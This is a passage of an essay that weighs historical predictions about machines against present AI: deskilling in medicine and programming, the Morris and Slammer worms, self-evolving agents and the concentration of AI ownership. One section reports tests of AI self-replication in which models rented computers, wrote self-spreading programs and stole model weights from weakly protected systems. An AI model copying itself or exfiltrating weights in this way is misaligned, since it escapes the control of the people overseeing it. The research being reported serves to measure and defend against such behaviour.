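Eliot and Forster predicted that people would decline as machines took over their work. The best evidence of declining skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a difference between the two groups might explain some of this fall of about a fifth, but even half of it would be alarming in three months.

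Programmers may be losing practice as well. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are anecdotes, and a programmer who supervises machines may be gaining other skills.

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. If the gap lasts, it could also affect skill, since people who never get a junior job have fewer chances to become good at a senior one.

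Eliot was wrong to expect that machines would take the humblest work first and replace inventors and calculators last. AI already writes programs and does mathematics, but London still lacks the brass button that Trost imagined would clean its streets. Researchers have not shown that AI has made anyone "pale, pulpy, and cretinous." Some evidence supports Forster's fear that people would forget how to do without the Machine, but only for particular skills. The general decline that both writers described has not happened.

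### Machines that reproduce unaided

Software met this prediction long before modern AI. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that spread to several thousand computers. When a machine was already running a copy, the worm still copied itself there one time in seven. The extra copies slowed many machines to a standstill, which Morris had not intended.

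The Slammer worm of January 2003 was only 376 bytes long. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the roughly 75,000 computers it could infect. It disrupted cash machines and airline bookings. Then it ran short of new computers to infect and network capacity, much as grey goo would run short of matter. Restarting a computer removed the worm, and Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier. Slammer's copies inherited its code but had no useful variation, so the worm did not evolve.

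A large AI model is much harder to spread because it can take up several hundred gigabytes, about a billion times as much as Slammer, and needs expensive chips to run. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the necessary skills separately in *RepliBench* (2025). The models it examined could rent computers online, write programs that spread themselves, and steal a model's weights from a weakly protected system, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. The institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat, but it later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The field moves quickly, and these results predate some of the self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cited against Boudry.

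Marshall predicted a machine that would make others like itself and dig its own coal, neither of which involves building a computer. No such machine exists, but his prediction still describes well what it would take for machines to manage without people.

### Selection as the builder of minds

Marshall and Barricelli looked to natural selection to produce capable machines, and George Dyson thought intelligence was already evolving in computer networks. So far they have mostly been wrong about the method, because engineers built today's language models mainly with gradient descent, not by selecting among random variants. I. J. Good came much closer when he predicted a vast artificial neural network that learned from reinforcement.

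Language models generally do not keep evolving once people start using them. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes them as fundamentally static because they cannot adjust their internal numbers when given a new task. An agent built around a model can still change its own memory, instructions or tools, but the survey calls fully autonomous self-evolution a goal rather than the present norm.

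Selection does play a part in some newer systems. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs, has language models propose changes to them, tests the results and builds on the best. It found a way to schedule work that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It also sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a similar method to raise its coding agents' score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%. In both systems, people chose the tests, and language models already trained by gradient descent produced the variants.

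Lo and Zhao offer a reason why selection alone has done so little. In their model, natural selection can only spread individuals that already have the best behaviour, so adaptation may take arbitrarily long if those individuals start out rare. Lineages that inherit what their members learn, as Lamarck imagined, adapt faster if the learning is effective enough, and those that also generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still. Testing more variants has diminishing returns, however. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed from testing *n* variants grows roughly as 2 ln *n*, so going from 10 to 100 only doubles the gain.

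### What the early writers missed

None of the early writers expected machines to learn mainly from what people had written. Good wanted to educate his machine like a child, and Marshall's machine learned from its own surroundings. Moravec came closest, because he saw that a machine could acquire human culture directly. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives them a task, which helps explain why they learned to program before they learned to sweep a street. It also means they start with human examples of kindness and deceit, whereas Eliot and Butler assumed machines would have neither.

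Copying also turned out to be much easier than building. A factory needed months to build each of Butler's engines, and von Neumann's machine had to assemble its copies piece by piece. A company can run another copy of a finished AI model as soon as it has a free computer. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main platform at any one time in August. Lo and Zhao recount OpenAI's announcement that some 10,000 agents had found a proposed solution to a famous problem about the flow of fluids in about 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that came to about 100 years of continuous labour. Copies can be useful without competing or evolving, but they can all share the same fault. Turing did foresee that machines would improve their thinking by talking to one another.

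Butler imagined a crowd of manufacturers, none of whom could affect the general course of machinery. A handful of companies now own the most capable AI systems, as Rossum's Universal Robots owned the formula in Čapek's play. A few owners could agree to slow down far more easily than thousands of mill owners could, if governments allowed it and the owners could check on one another. They can also keep outsiders from learning how fast they are going. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster, but he acknowledged that the omissions make METR's work harder to check (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic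 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).
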